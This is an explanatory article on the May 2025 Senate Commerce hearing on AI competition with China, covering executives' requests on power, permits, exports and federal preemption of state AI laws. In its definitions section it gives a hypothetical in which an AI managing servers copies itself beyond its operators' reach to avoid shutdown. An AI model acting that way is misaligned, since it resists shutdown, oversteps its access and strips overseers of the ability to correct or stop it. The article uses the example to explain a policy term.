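# The May 2025 Senate hearing on winning the AI race: what the executives asked for, and what happened to the warning about losing control of AI

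## What was the hearing, and why was it held in May 2025?

On Thursday 8 May 2025, four technology executives testified to the US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation about how the country could stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence (AI). Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the hearing, titled "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation". Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, was the ranking member, the committee's senior member from the minority party. The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD; Michael Intrator, chief executive of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power; and Brad Smith, president of Microsoft.

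In 2023, Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. At the May 2025 hearing, he told Cruz that a government prior-approval process for AI would be "disastrous", so people ask whether the hearing marked a retreat. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, an annotated text of the hearing for Tech Policy Press, described a "notable shift in posture" among some of the industry's leaders. The shift matters most to those who had taken the 2023 request as a sign that the companies feared losing control of what they were building.

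The hearing ran from 10:02 a.m. to 1:13 p.m. The official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), lists 22 of the committee's 28 members as attending, ten Republicans and twelve Democrats. Senators then had a week to submit written questions, called questions for the record, and the witnesses had until 29 May to answer. The record's appendix includes those answers.

The Senate Commerce Committee's notice, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), said the hearing would examine how "removing regulatory barriers on the AI supply chain" could speed up innovation. In it, Cruz contrasted outracing China with saddling developers with European-style rules. A witness who wanted to talk about the dangers of AI would have been straying from the subject, and the panel included no independent researcher and no critic of the industry. If an executive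 said little about a risk at this hearing, that is therefore weaker evidence of a changed mind than it would be at a hearing on oversight.

### Who the witnesses were to one another

The committee divided the supply chain into infrastructure, hardware and software, and chose its witnesses to match. Smith brought a chart of the "AI stack", the industry's term for the layers an AI service depends on. His version put data centres, chips and electricity at the bottom, AI models in the middle, and applications such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot on top.

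The four companies do a good deal of business with one another. AMD designs processors, including the accelerators used to train and run AI models, and Su described "deep partnerships" with both Microsoft and OpenAI. CoreWeave started in a garage, where its founders used graphics processing units (GPUs) to mine cryptocurrency. GPUs also suit AI, and by the end of 2024 the company was operating more than 250,000 of them in 32 data centres. It had been publicly traded for six weeks when Intrator testified. In his written statement, he put the company's contract to supply OpenAI with computing capacity at nearly $12 billion, about six times CoreWeave's 2024 revenue.

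Microsoft, which was spending more than $80 billion that fiscal year on land, power, chips and buildings, also supplied OpenAI with infrastructure. In his written answers, Altman named Microsoft and the software company Oracle as partners that had so far handled the choice of data-centre sites. OpenAI was thus the customer in most of these dealings, though most of its own customers were outside this group. Altman said ChatGPT had more than 500 million users a week.

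Smith told the senators that the companies were "all in this together" and that each one's success depended on the others. He meant it as an argument for supporting the whole industry. It is also a reason to count the panel's agreement on policy as less than four independent opinions, since a rule that slowed OpenAI's next model would cost CoreWeave and Microsoft money too. But their interests were not identical. Su argued for open technical standards, which would help AMD compete with Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, while the only chips Intrator named in his written statement were Nvidia's.

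### Washington in early 2025

Federal policy on AI changed in the fifteen weeks before the hearing. In October 2023, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which set out eight principles for developing and governing the technology. The order required AI companies to submit their safety tests to the government, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda he cancelled in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

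Three days later he signed a replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. The deadline fell in late July, so the plan was still unfinished in May and companies had good reason to say what they wanted in it. CoreWeave's written testimony refers senators to the submission its trade association had already made.

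Also in January, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek unsettled American investors with a capable, openly available model, and its consumer app briefly passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded AI tool. Cruz asked each witness how big a deal this had been. "Not a huge deal," said Altman, who praised the company's researchers but saw no sign that its app would displace his. Su and Smith placed it somewhere between a shock and a non-event. Smith pointed out that DeepSeek had only about 200 employees when it released the models, almost all of them within four years of leaving university. Intrator thought it mainly affected public opinion, by showing a much wider audience that China was a serious competitor. Alarm over DeepSeek helped make a hearing about "winning the race" timely, but it was stronger outside the industry than among the executives who testified.

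The same month, Altman had joined Trump and the heads of Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to announce Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. Its first site was in Abilene, in Cruz's home state, and Altman had visited it the day before he testified. Cruz cited Stargate and a CoreWeave data centre in Plano, Texas, as results of the new administration's approach. But announcing an investment does not mean the capacity has been built, and companies take years to plan projects of this size, so it is hard to credit them to a government less than four months old.

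The Biden administration had issued the AI diffusion rule in its last days. The rule sorted countries into tiers and limited exports of advanced chips and of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone needs to run a copy of it. Smith objected above all to the caps on how many GPUs companies could ship to second-tier countries, which included Switzerland, Poland, India and Israel. Cruz and Cantwell had jointly urged Biden not to adopt the rule, and by the day of the hearing Trump had confirmed that he planned to rescind it.

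### What Cruz and Cantwell argued

Cruz opened by presenting a choice between the American and European approaches to regulating the internet. In the 1990s, he said, the US government deliberately regulated it lightly. Congress deregulated through the Telecommunications Act of 1996, President Bill Clinton negotiated treaties that protected American technology exports, and in 1998 Congress stopped the states from taxing the internet. By 2000 the country had seen five straight years of record gains in productivity and investment. Europe regulated heavily instead. By Cruz's figures, the two economies were almost the same size in 1993, and by 2025 the American one was more than 50 percent larger.

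Cruz then turned to AI, arguing that Biden's order had tried to align the United States with Europe and had inspired similar bills in state legislatures, and that the result would be to hand the lead to China. He objected to lighter measures as well as heavy regulation. He called proposals for a testing regime and for government guidance documents on best practice "a wolf in sheep's clothing", and complained that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such things. Altman, who was there to testify, had asked for considerably stronger measures in 2023. Cruz promised a bill to create a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can try out products under relaxed rules, and said it would also prevent "needless state overregulation".

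The economic history supports Cruz's argument less than he suggested. He attributed the gap with Europe to technology and to shale oil and gas, and internet policy had nothing to do with the second. He had a better source for his narrower claim about AI, a European Commission report. By his account, it found that EU firms attract only 6 percent of the world's funding for AI start-ups and blamed European regulation. But the comparison with the 1990s is weak evidence about rules for the few most capable models, which differ from rules that raise costs for small software companies. The witnesses did not press him on any of this. Altman set aside his prepared remarks, said that the chairman had inspired him, and talked about growing up with a computer in an attic in St. Louis during the internet boom.

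Cantwell said "I am all for winning," but she disagreed about how to win the race. She wanted the government to do more, beginning with technical standards. The bills that the committee had passed the year before, which stalled at the end of the session, included several on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. She wanted standards like the shared protocols of the early internet, which helped it grow faster by letting any machine communicate with any other. Cruz later replied that "standards" is often a code word for regulations. They were partly talking about different things, because the word covers both a common file format and a safety test that a product has to pass.

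She also asked for public money. She wanted the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, to keep its budget, and Congress to build on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States. She also asked for power and electricians, because data centres might soon account for up to 12 percent of the country's electricity demand.

The rest of her case concerned allies. As a warning, she cited Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, whose products spread through much of the world before Western governments decided they were a security risk and wanted them removed. To avoid a repeat, she proposed a "tech NATO", in which the five most technologically advanced democracies would agree on rules and tell everyone else not to buy from suppliers with a government back door. She thought Trump's tariffs were making enemies of the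 countries such an alliance would need. The Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*, a summary of her part in the hearing, also stresses this complaint and her objection to using export controls as a bargaining chip in trade talks.

Neither opening statement mentioned people losing control of AI. Cruz used the word "dangerous" once, to criticise Biden's order for describing AI that way, and Cantwell was concerned about the danger of a foreign supplier. The witnesses were answering two senators who disagreed about the role of government but both mainly feared that the United States would come second in AI.

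### The terms of the dispute

*Loss of control* means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. For example, a program that manages a company's servers might copy itself to machines its operators cannot reach before they try to shut it down. Misuse is a separate problem, in which the system does what a person tells it to and the person means harm. Smith was talking about misuse when he spoke, near the end of the hearing, about preventing the use of a model to create a pandemic or a nuclear weapon.

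*Prior approval*, or pre-approval, is a rule that bars a developer from releasing a model, or even training it, until a public authority consents. In the United States, for example, a manufacturer cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Biden's requirement to hand over safety tests, as CIO Dive describes it, was a duty to report and gave the government no veto. Early access is not prior approval either. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the federal government access to their most advanced models 30 days before public release. Defense One (2026) reported that the same order forbids agencies to impose licensing or preclearance requirements, so a company may release a model even if officials object.

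*Licensing* is a form of prior approval in which the developer must hold a permit that the authority can later withdraw. An airline, for example, needs a certificate to carry passengers and can lose it if it stops meeting the safety rules. The agency that Altman proposed in 2023 would have had this power over the developers of the most capable models. Licensing is the stronger tool because the authority keeps its leverage after the product is on the market.

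Cruz and the witnesses used *light-touch regulation* to mean few, national and mostly non-binding rules, modeled on 1990s internet policy. OpenAI's work with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal office that examined models for national-security risks, would fit this description because no law required the company to take part. In his written answers, Altman called it a good model of voluntary partnership. But the phrase covered different views of the government's role. Altman said he was fine with a government body adopting standards once the industry had worked out what they should be, while Cruz thought even official guidance documents went too far.

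*Federal preemption* is when a federal law bars states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject. Cruz's internet tax moratorium is an example. While it was in force, no state could introduce a new tax on internet access. He described it as a ten-year measure, but the original 1998 act ran for three years and Congress kept renewing it. The length matters a little because his last question to the four executives was whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state regulation of AI, or some other form of preemption.

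## What did the four executives ask for, and how did competition with China support it?

The executives mostly asked for help building data centres faster and for more freedom to sell American AI abroad. Senator Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, gave each of them five words or less to say what they needed from the government. Smith began with "More electricians." Intrator wanted it to be easier to "build large things", Su wanted policies that would help the industry "run faster", and Altman finished with "Sensible policy." In their fuller requests, which are in the Senate Commerce Committee's record, all four wanted more electricity, more skilled people and simpler export rules, and everyone but Su asked for faster permits. Each of them used competition with China to support their case.

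### Power, permits and electricians

Altman (2025) based his request for infrastructure on the claim, in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If so, each equal step in intelligence requires multiplying the resources. If one step takes ten times the computing power, two steps take a hundred times. Spending on that scale makes sense only if the benefits grow even faster than the costs. Altman believed they do, calling the social value of steadily rising intelligence "super-exponential".

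He gave no evidence for that belief, and the case for ever larger data centres depends on it. The logarithm has better support, because researchers have found regular relationships between computing power and how well a model predicts text. But intelligence has no agreed unit, and it is not the same as predicting text. Value to society also differs from revenue. In his written answers, Altman told Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, that OpenAI was not yet profitable.

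Intrator, whose company CoreWeave sells high-performance computing, made a similar case. He said that the computing power behind the most advanced models had grown about 100,000-fold between 2018 and 2025. That is a little over fivefold a year, slightly more than the four- to fivefold growth given in the title of the report he cited, from the research group Epoch AI. He concluded that high-performance computing was the main limit on AI development.

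The companies planned to build far more than they already ran. CoreWeave's roughly 250,000 GPUs drew about 360 megawatts, and the company had contracts for 1.3 gigawatts, enough for some 900,000 GPUs at the same power per GPU. Altman told Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, that OpenAI had proposed or was already building a 10-gigawatt facility, which would draw nearly 28 times the power CoreWeave was using. Stargate's partners likewise gave $500 billion as the amount they intended to invest. Intrator cited a federal report which found that data centres used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and projected that they would use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. The width of that range shows that the forecasters were unsure how much power the industry would need.

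Smith had the most specific complaint about permits. He said Microsoft had 872 permit applications in more than 40 countries the last time he looked. In the United States, the company could typically get state and local permits in six to nine months, he said, but the Army Corps of Engineers' federal wetlands permit often took 18 to 24 months. On those figures, faster state permitting would do little to speed up a project on a site with wetlands.

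Smith wanted agencies to commit to reliable timelines and one lead agency to guide each project through permitting. This is a modest request that Congress could grant without changing what the wetlands rules protect. But the evidence is one company's experience, and Smith did not say how many of the 872 applications were American or how many of Microsoft's sites had needed the wetlands permit. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked Intrator to be as specific as he could about permitting delays. Intrator called the process "excruciating" and offered to give details later.

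Smith wrote in his statement that a national shortage of workers, including electricians and pipefitters, is perhaps the biggest obstacle to building more data centres. Microsoft estimated that the United States would have to recruit and train half a million new electricians over the next decade to meet its growing electricity needs in general. Smith proposed steering existing federal apprenticeship money toward regions with large AI projects. If he was right about the shortage, faster permits alone would leave more approved sites waiting for the same workers.

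Several senators asked who would pay for the power. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, cited a Washington Post report that demand from data centres could raise household bills by as much as 20 percent. Smith replied that Microsoft pays to add as much electricity to the grid as it uses. For a Wisconsin site that needed about 400 megawatts, he said, the company had asked regulators to raise its own rates so that the neighbours would not have to pay for grid improvements. Altman thought AI would not push rates up, and might even help bring them down, if companies could build power plants easily and at a reasonable profit.

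Altman told Budd, a North Carolina Republican, that he could think of no more important long-term investment for the country than energy. He expected the cost of AI to eventually converge on the cost of electricity. He thought the extra power would probably come from natural gas in the short term, and he hoped it would later come from advanced nuclear fission and fusion. He also wrote that government support for fusion research and pilot projects could be crucial for companies trying to raise capital. He had mentioned his own work with Helion, a fusion company, in his opening remarks. When Markey asked in writing how many gigawatt-hours OpenAI had used to train GPT-4.1, Altman described the company's efforts to save energy but gave no figure.

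### Training data, researchers and public money

Altman told Cruz that AI systems have three main inputs, which are computing power, algorithms and data. He warned that if American rules on training data were not competitive with those elsewhere, "things can fall apart". The dispute over training data is largely about copyright. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, quoted an OpenAI letter predicting that Chinese developers would have "unfettered access to data", including copyrighted data. She asked Altman whether the United States should move closer to China's approach to intellectual property. He said it should keep its existing law, including fair use, which permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent.

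That reply doesn't address the difficult question of whether training a commercial model counts as fair use. Smith expected Congress to settle some of the copyright questions and the courts to settle others. Schatz suspected that the companies simply wanted to pay as little as possible for their inputs. Smith said he had agreed with Schatz up to that point.

Competition with China is a reason for American developers to have the data, but they could have it and still pay for it. A high enough price could put them behind Chinese competitors, but nobody at the hearing estimated what that price might be. Smith also asked the federal government to publish more of its own datasets in a form that developers could use. That request was easier to grant, and granting it would also help universities and start-ups.

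Su described shortages of researchers with doctorates who can design the largest models, engineers who can apply AI in fields such as medicine, and semiconductor engineers and technicians who work on the hardware. She and Smith both wanted the United States to attract more skilled people from abroad. Smith said the main American advantage over fifty years of digital technology had been bringing in the world's best people and giving them access to venture capital. Senator Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, asked him whether it was in the national interest for American investors to fund Chinese AI companies. Smith called it a good question and returned to the need to "bring the people here".

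Some of the requests were for a larger government role. Smith wanted Congress to put more money into basic research at universities and the National Science Foundation. Su asked for tax incentives and refundable research credits for chip design, which she thought earlier legislation might have neglected. She also asked for investment in advanced packaging, which combines several chips into one unit. Most high-end packaging capacity was in Asia, so she had a reasonable security argument for this. AMD designs its chips and pays other companies to make them, so a subsidy for design would reach it more directly than one for factories.

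The Trump administration was cutting research budgets at the time, and Democratic senators repeatedly invited the witnesses to object. Tammy Duckworth of Illinois asked about the national laboratories, the Department of Energy's research centres. All four executives praised the laboratories, and Smith worried that the country might take its research system for granted, but none of them condemned the cuts. Cantwell asked in writing how cuts at the National Science Foundation would affect OpenAI's search for talent, and Altman replied by praising the foundation. Su wrote that if the federal government spent less on university research, the private sector would have to spend more. Asked whether tariffs would raise the cost of AI infrastructure, she said AMD supported bringing manufacturing back to the United States and that no single country could do all of it.

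If the race with China was as close as the executives said, they had grounds to object strongly to research cuts and to tariffs on components. But they invoked the race most forcefully on permits and exports, where the administration already agreed with them. Immigration is a partial exception, since Su and Smith pressed for it with little encouragement from Republicans.

### How the argument from China ran

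None of the four set out the whole argument, though Smith came close. Pieced together from their statements and answers, it goes like this:

1. The United States leads China in AI, but only narrowly.
2. The winner will be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts.
3. Other countries will adopt American AI only if they can rely on being able to buy it, and if American companies have the power and computing capacity to supply it before China does.
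4. So the federal government should remove whatever delays building and exporting.

The evidence for a narrow American lead came mostly from the witnesses' own statements. Altman thought that American models were the best in the world but that the lead was "not a huge amount of time". Su said the United States was ahead in chips and that China was catching up. Intrator thought the country was ahead in infrastructure too, but called the difficulty of building very large projects its Achilles heel. Smith expected the race to remain close.

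The estimates of the US lead over China came from senators. Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, said China was two to six months behind on language models and perhaps a couple of years behind on chips. Lummis said the lead had shrunk to about six months. Neither gave a source, and no witness corrected them or offered a measurement. The executives presumably had better information than the senators, but they also had an interest in the lead sounding real and easy to lose, because a comfortable lead would have weakened the case for moving quickly.

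DeepSeek was the best evidence that the lead in models was short. Su and Smith made similar points about it, saying that engineers who face constraints find other ways of doing things. People who favour looser export rules can take this to mean that limits on chips do not stop a good Chinese team, but a team that works around a chip shortage will still struggle to serve hundreds of millions of users or run many large experiments at once. Schmitt described a much longer American lead in chips than in models. If he was right, chips were the stronger American advantage and the one that freer exports would share most directly.

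### Does winning mean selling the most?

Smith said the most important factor in the race would be whose technology the rest of the world adopted most broadly. By his figures, 18 percent of the world's people live in China, 4 percent in the United States and 78 percent elsewhere. He expected network effects, in which a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, to decide the contest. Like Cantwell, he gave the example of Huawei, which entered many developing countries with subsidised products and proved hard to dislodge.

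Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, noticed that this was only one way to define the race. He asked the witnesses whether the country wanted foreign developers to build on American infrastructure or foreign consumers to use American applications. Altman said the two were "heavily interrelated" and that he wanted the whole world to use American chips and services like ChatGPT. Kim then asked whether a country that built on American infrastructure would end up using American applications. Altman replied, "It probably does make it marginally more likely."

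This answer weakens the argument considerably. If selling a country chips makes it only slightly more likely to use ChatGPT, the main benefit of exporting chips is the sales themselves. Altman also gave two other reasons to care about the whole stack. He said nobody could be sure that a model trained on untrusted equipment was free of back doors or corrupted data, and he expected the layers to become harder to separate as companies designed them together.

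He may turn out to be right about that, but in 2025 Microsoft was separating them without much trouble. Smith told Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, that Microsoft barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app and kept the app out of its store, because it sent data to China and produced content that people would associate with Chinese propaganda. The underlying model was open, so Microsoft could examine it and change it to remove what Smith called harmful side effects. A customer who runs that modified model on Microsoft's servers has adopted both Chinese and American technology, so it is hard to say which country has won.

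The Huawei comparison also fits some layers better than others. A phone company that replaces its network equipment has to buy and install new hardware, while switching to a different AI model is often much easier. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, asked Altman in writing about customers who become trapped with one supplier. He replied that firms typically work with several models and developers, which reduces the risk. This is reassuring for customers, but it is difficult to reconcile with the idea that whoever gets there first will be hard to replace. The comparison is stronger for chips and data centres, since customers spend a lot of money on the equipment and write software to suit it.

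Altman had a better argument for models and applications, which was that products improve through use. When people rely on a service for their hardest daily tasks, the company learns things that a competitor with good chips and a good model cannot easily copy. Su described a similar cycle in which wider adoption attracts more developers, who improve the technology and extend the lead. While making his argument to Schmitt, Altman admitted that he was "talking my book a little bit", an investor's phrase for recommending what one already owns. By his account ChatGPT was the most widely adopted AI service in the world, so OpenAI was already winning the race as he defined it. He added that he did believe the argument, and there is no particular reason to doubt him. But because he stood to gain from it, the argument needed some independent evidence, which no witness at the hearing could provide.

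A larger problem is that a country can gain market share by giving up some of its advantage in computing power. When AMD sells an accelerator to a data centre abroad, the American share of the chip market goes up, but while advanced chips are scarce, the sale also leaves fewer of them for data centres in the United States. This matters a good deal if the country that can train and run the most capable models wins the race, though hardly at all if the race is about influence through trade.

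Su's cycle partly answers this, since sales abroad help pay for the next generation of chips. The executives also said that buyers who could not get American technology would turn to China's. Intrator told Cantwell that "nature abhors a vacuum", and he thought countries would prefer inferior technology to none. That is a reason for them to want Chinese chips, but it doesn't show that China could supply enough. Smith wrote that China was offering developing countries subsidised access to "scarce chips". If chips were scarce in China too, the country could not have filled a large gap quickly, and the United States had more time than the warnings about first movers implied. The warnings are more convincing over a longer period, in which Chinese manufacturers can expand.

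Adoption is a sensible measure of commercial influence but a poor definition of the whole race, and the witnesses themselves did not always use it. Intrator said in his opening remarks that the country that leads in infrastructure would set the global economic agenda. When the witnesses discussed power, they usually compared what the two countries could build. Smith warned the senators never to underestimate China's ability to build power plants, perhaps faster than any other country. More American power stations would help the United States compete on both adoption and infrastructure, which is one reason the domestic requests were less controversial than the ones on exports.

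Even if the race is real, it does not justify removing every delay. Deciding on a wetlands permit faster does the public little harm if the agency still does the same review. The executives applied the same reasoning to state AI laws and to prior approval, where a safeguard may require the delay. Competition with China gives the United States more to lose by waiting, but that does not mean the safeguard is worth less than the time it takes.

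### What should replace the diffusion rule?

Near the end of the hearing, Cruz asked each witness what should replace the AI diffusion rule, if anything. He said Nvidia wanted American chips everywhere, even in China, while others wanted to restrict at least the most advanced processors. All four executives accepted that some restrictions were necessary, and none adopted Nvidia's position on China.

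Su wanted simple rules that protected the technology, that allies could follow, and that were stable enough for companies to plan around. Intrator put national security first and complained that the industry had had too little chance to help write the old rule. Altman wanted policy to aim at "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion". He said OpenAI would keep its biggest data centres, core research and model training in the United States, and build centres for inference, the everyday running of trained models, with partners abroad.

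Smith had the most developed plan. He would drop the caps on second-tier countries, which he thought had signalled to 120 nations that they could not count on American supply. Companies could export even the most advanced GPUs, but only to data centres run by a trusted provider that met physical and cybersecurity standards. Exporters would have to keep the chips from being diverted, and operators would have to keep out users such as the Chinese military. The rules would also forbid certain uses, including work on biological or nuclear weapons.

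These conditions deal with theft and misuse, but they do not limit how much of the world's computing power ends up outside the United States, as a cap does, however crudely. Altman's division between training at home and inference abroad comes closer to addressing that, but he described it as his company's intention and did not propose it as a rule. It would also be hard to enforce, because many of the GPUs that run models can train them too. Altman wrote that OpenAI had found ways to make models more intelligent by using more computing power during inference, so a large inference centre would be a strategic asset even if it did no training.

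Looser rules suited both companies. Microsoft was building AI infrastructure in more than 40 countries, and its partners included G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a second-tier country under the Biden rule. Microsoft would presumably expect to qualify as a trusted provider. OpenAI was promoting OpenAI for Countries, a programme in which it would help foreign governments build data-centre capacity and they would invest in Stargate in return.

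Schatz asked Altman in writing why the UAE was a trustworthy partner and what it would have to do to make him reconsider. Altman answered the first question mainly by describing the country's ambitions in AI, and added that American companies should not "sit on the sidelines" while it pursued them. He answered the second by saying that foreign partnerships would succeed only if they followed the American government's standards for security and compliance, and that foreign governments would have to obey OpenAI's usage policies. He did not name any action that would end the cooperation. In effect, he was relying on the American government to set the limits while it was dismantling its main ones.

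On 13 May, five days after the hearing, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the diffusion rule and would issue a replacement later. Older export controls on advanced chips stayed in force. The decision removed the caps Smith had objected to before companies had to comply with them, but the department had not yet decided which of the security conditions he wanted to keep would be in the new rule.

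## What did "light touch" mean for state AI laws?

All four executives wanted the federal government, not the states, to set the rules for AI, but they said very little about what the federal rules should contain. The subject came up twice, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's record. Senator Lummis described the AI frameworks that California, Texas and other states had considered as "significantly burdensome", and asked Altman what a "patchwork" of state rules would do to American competitiveness. "I think it would be quite bad," he said. He found it very difficult to imagine complying with 50 different sets of regulation, and said legislators in many states had proposed dozens of bills, several of which could pass. He preferred "one Federal framework that is light touch".

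Lummis asked whether anyone disagreed with him about the patchwork of state laws, and nobody did. Intrator added that a company could invest heavily in infrastructure and then find it stuck in a state whose rules kept the company from using it fully.

Cruz returned to the subject in his closing question, asking about a ten-year "learning period" for the states or some other form of preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a ten-year learning period meant, but that one light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me". Su said she would very much appreciate an aligned federal approach with "really thoughtful regulation", and Intrator agreed with both. Smith came closest to endorsing the learning period itself. He liked the idea of giving the country time, said many details still needed work, and thought it would help the industry if the federal government could lead, "especially in the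 areas around product safety and pre-release reviews".

Smith was the only witness to name something that federal rules should cover: a pre-release review of models. He did not say whether the officials conducting it could block a model. It was an odd suggestion to make to Cruz, who had opened the hearing by attacking proposals for a testing regime. Cruz adjourned without asking him about it.

### Replacing state rules or just barring them

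Federal preemption comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law override state law when the two conflict. Congress can also name a category of state law to displace. Courts sometimes find field preemption, meaning that federal rules are so extensive that they leave no room for state rules on the same subject. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, gives the example of nuclear power. Courts read the Atomic Energy Act as displacing state laws on building and operating reactors, but states kept many other laws that affect the plants.

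When Congress overrides state rules, it usually replaces them with a federal rule. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a history published by the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) describe how food manufacturers in the late 1980s asked Congress to override a growing number of state labelling laws. Congress did so, but it also wrote tough national rules and let the states enforce them. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that, under a Supreme Court ruling, Congress may not simply forbid states to legislate in a field, but has to create a federal scheme that regulates the private companies or people involved.

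Congress has sometimes decided that nobody should regulate. In 1978 it stopped the states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and cut back federal regulation of them too. Cruz's favourite precedent, the moratorium on internet access taxes, was similar. But Bullock points out that both laws dealt with narrow, well-understood categories. The airline law left states free to license pilots, zone land around airports and make airlines pay for damaged luggage. A general ban on state AI regulation would cover everything from election deepfakes to hiring software, so the internet tax moratorium is a poor precedent.

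The answers at the hearing fit a plan to replace state AI laws with federal rules better than a plan to ban state laws and put nothing in their place. Altman asked for a federal framework and Su for thoughtful regulation, and neither said that states should stop regulating AI before Congress had written any rules. But a "light touch" framework could contain so few rules that the two plans would differ little in practice.

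### Should there be one national rule?

The case for a national rule is strongest for the development of the largest models. A developer spends an enormous amount to train a model, then serves it to customers everywhere at a relatively low cost per customer. Fu and Phillips-Robins consider this market more national than those for most uses of AI. If California required a change to the model itself, the developer would probably make the same change for customers in Texas, who have no vote in California. Several Republican supporters of preemption objected to California and New York setting national policy this way.

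The federal government also has expertise that fifty states would struggle to copy, especially on national security. A state agency is badly placed to judge whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

Bullock, who opposed the broad moratorium, accepts that premature rules can lock an industry into a bad approach. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because the states keep passing different laws.

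The estimates of what a patchwork would cost are much weaker. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, a number that often causes more alarm than it should, since only 131 of them became law that year.

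The main argument on the other side is that Congress may never write the national rule. In his written answers, Smith cited an industry estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost more than $1 trillion over ten years, and said Microsoft had been asking for a comprehensive federal privacy law since 2005. Twenty years later, Congress still hadn't passed one, so a state that had waited for it would have gone all that time without a comprehensive privacy law.

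States can also learn from each other's mistakes, and nobody knows yet which AI problems will matter most. Bullock asks readers to imagine Congress banning state regulation of electricity soon after it reached American homes in the 1880s. The federal government would have ended up licensing electricians and deciding which towns should bury their power lines.

In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins looked for the feared conflict between state laws and did not find it. Forty-one states had passed 107 AI laws in 2024, but most were narrow. Twenty-two states had acted against AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other non-consensual sexual imagery, and 17 had restricted AI in political advertising or required advertisers to disclose it. Only Colorado had placed broad duties on developers. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill on extreme risks. Texas, one of Lummis's two examples,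 narrowed its bill considerably before passing it in June 2025.

Altman's 50 sets of regulation were therefore a forecast. Even if it came true, companies could often comply with several rules by following the strictest, as long as no two contradicted each other. Carmakers adapted to two emissions standards, one for California and one for the rest of the country. Congress can also act quickly against a state that goes too far. Less than a month after Vermont began requiring labels on genetically modified food, Congress and President Obama replaced its law with a much weaker federal standard.

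All this is a good reason for a federal rule on developing frontier models, but it gives little reason to stop states from regulating how landlords, employers or police forces use AI. It also doesn't justify removing state rules on frontier models before a federal rule exists, unless having no rule is better than having several different ones.

### The moratorium and the 99 to 1 vote

On 11 May 2025, three days after the hearing, House Republicans published a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's budget bill. They had probably been working on it before Cruz asked his question, so the timing is not evidence that the hearing led to it. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

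The moratorium would have stopped states, cities and counties from enforcing laws that specifically regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. General laws, such as ordinary fraud statutes, would have remained enforceable. Bullock writes that the moratorium would have nearly eliminated targeted state regulation and "replaced it with nothing".

In the Senate, Cruz's committee published a draft on 5 June that kept the ten-year period but tied it to $500 million in new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. States that wanted the money could not regulate AI during that time. Over the last weekend of June, Cruz negotiated a compromise with Senator Blackburn, who wanted to protect Tennessee's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. It shortened the period to five years and added exemptions for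 child safety and for artists. Blackburn then backed out and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision.

The Senate adopted the amendment at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, by 99 votes to 1. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only no vote (Senate Press Gallery, 2025). Even Cruz voted to remove the provision. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that he said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it.

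The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption, because once the deal had collapsed they had little to gain by voting for the provision. But the opposition was large and came from both parties. A majority of Republican governors had signed a letter against the moratorium, and Blackburn said on the Senate floor that states were protecting children and entertainers while Congress failed to legislate.

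Brown and O'Brien also report that prominent technology leaders welcomed the idea after Cruz raised it at the May hearing, and they quote Altman's remark about 50 sets of regulation. Altman made that remark to Lummis, before Cruz mentioned a learning period. It is good evidence that he wanted preemption, which OpenAI had already requested in March, but not that he supported this moratorium.

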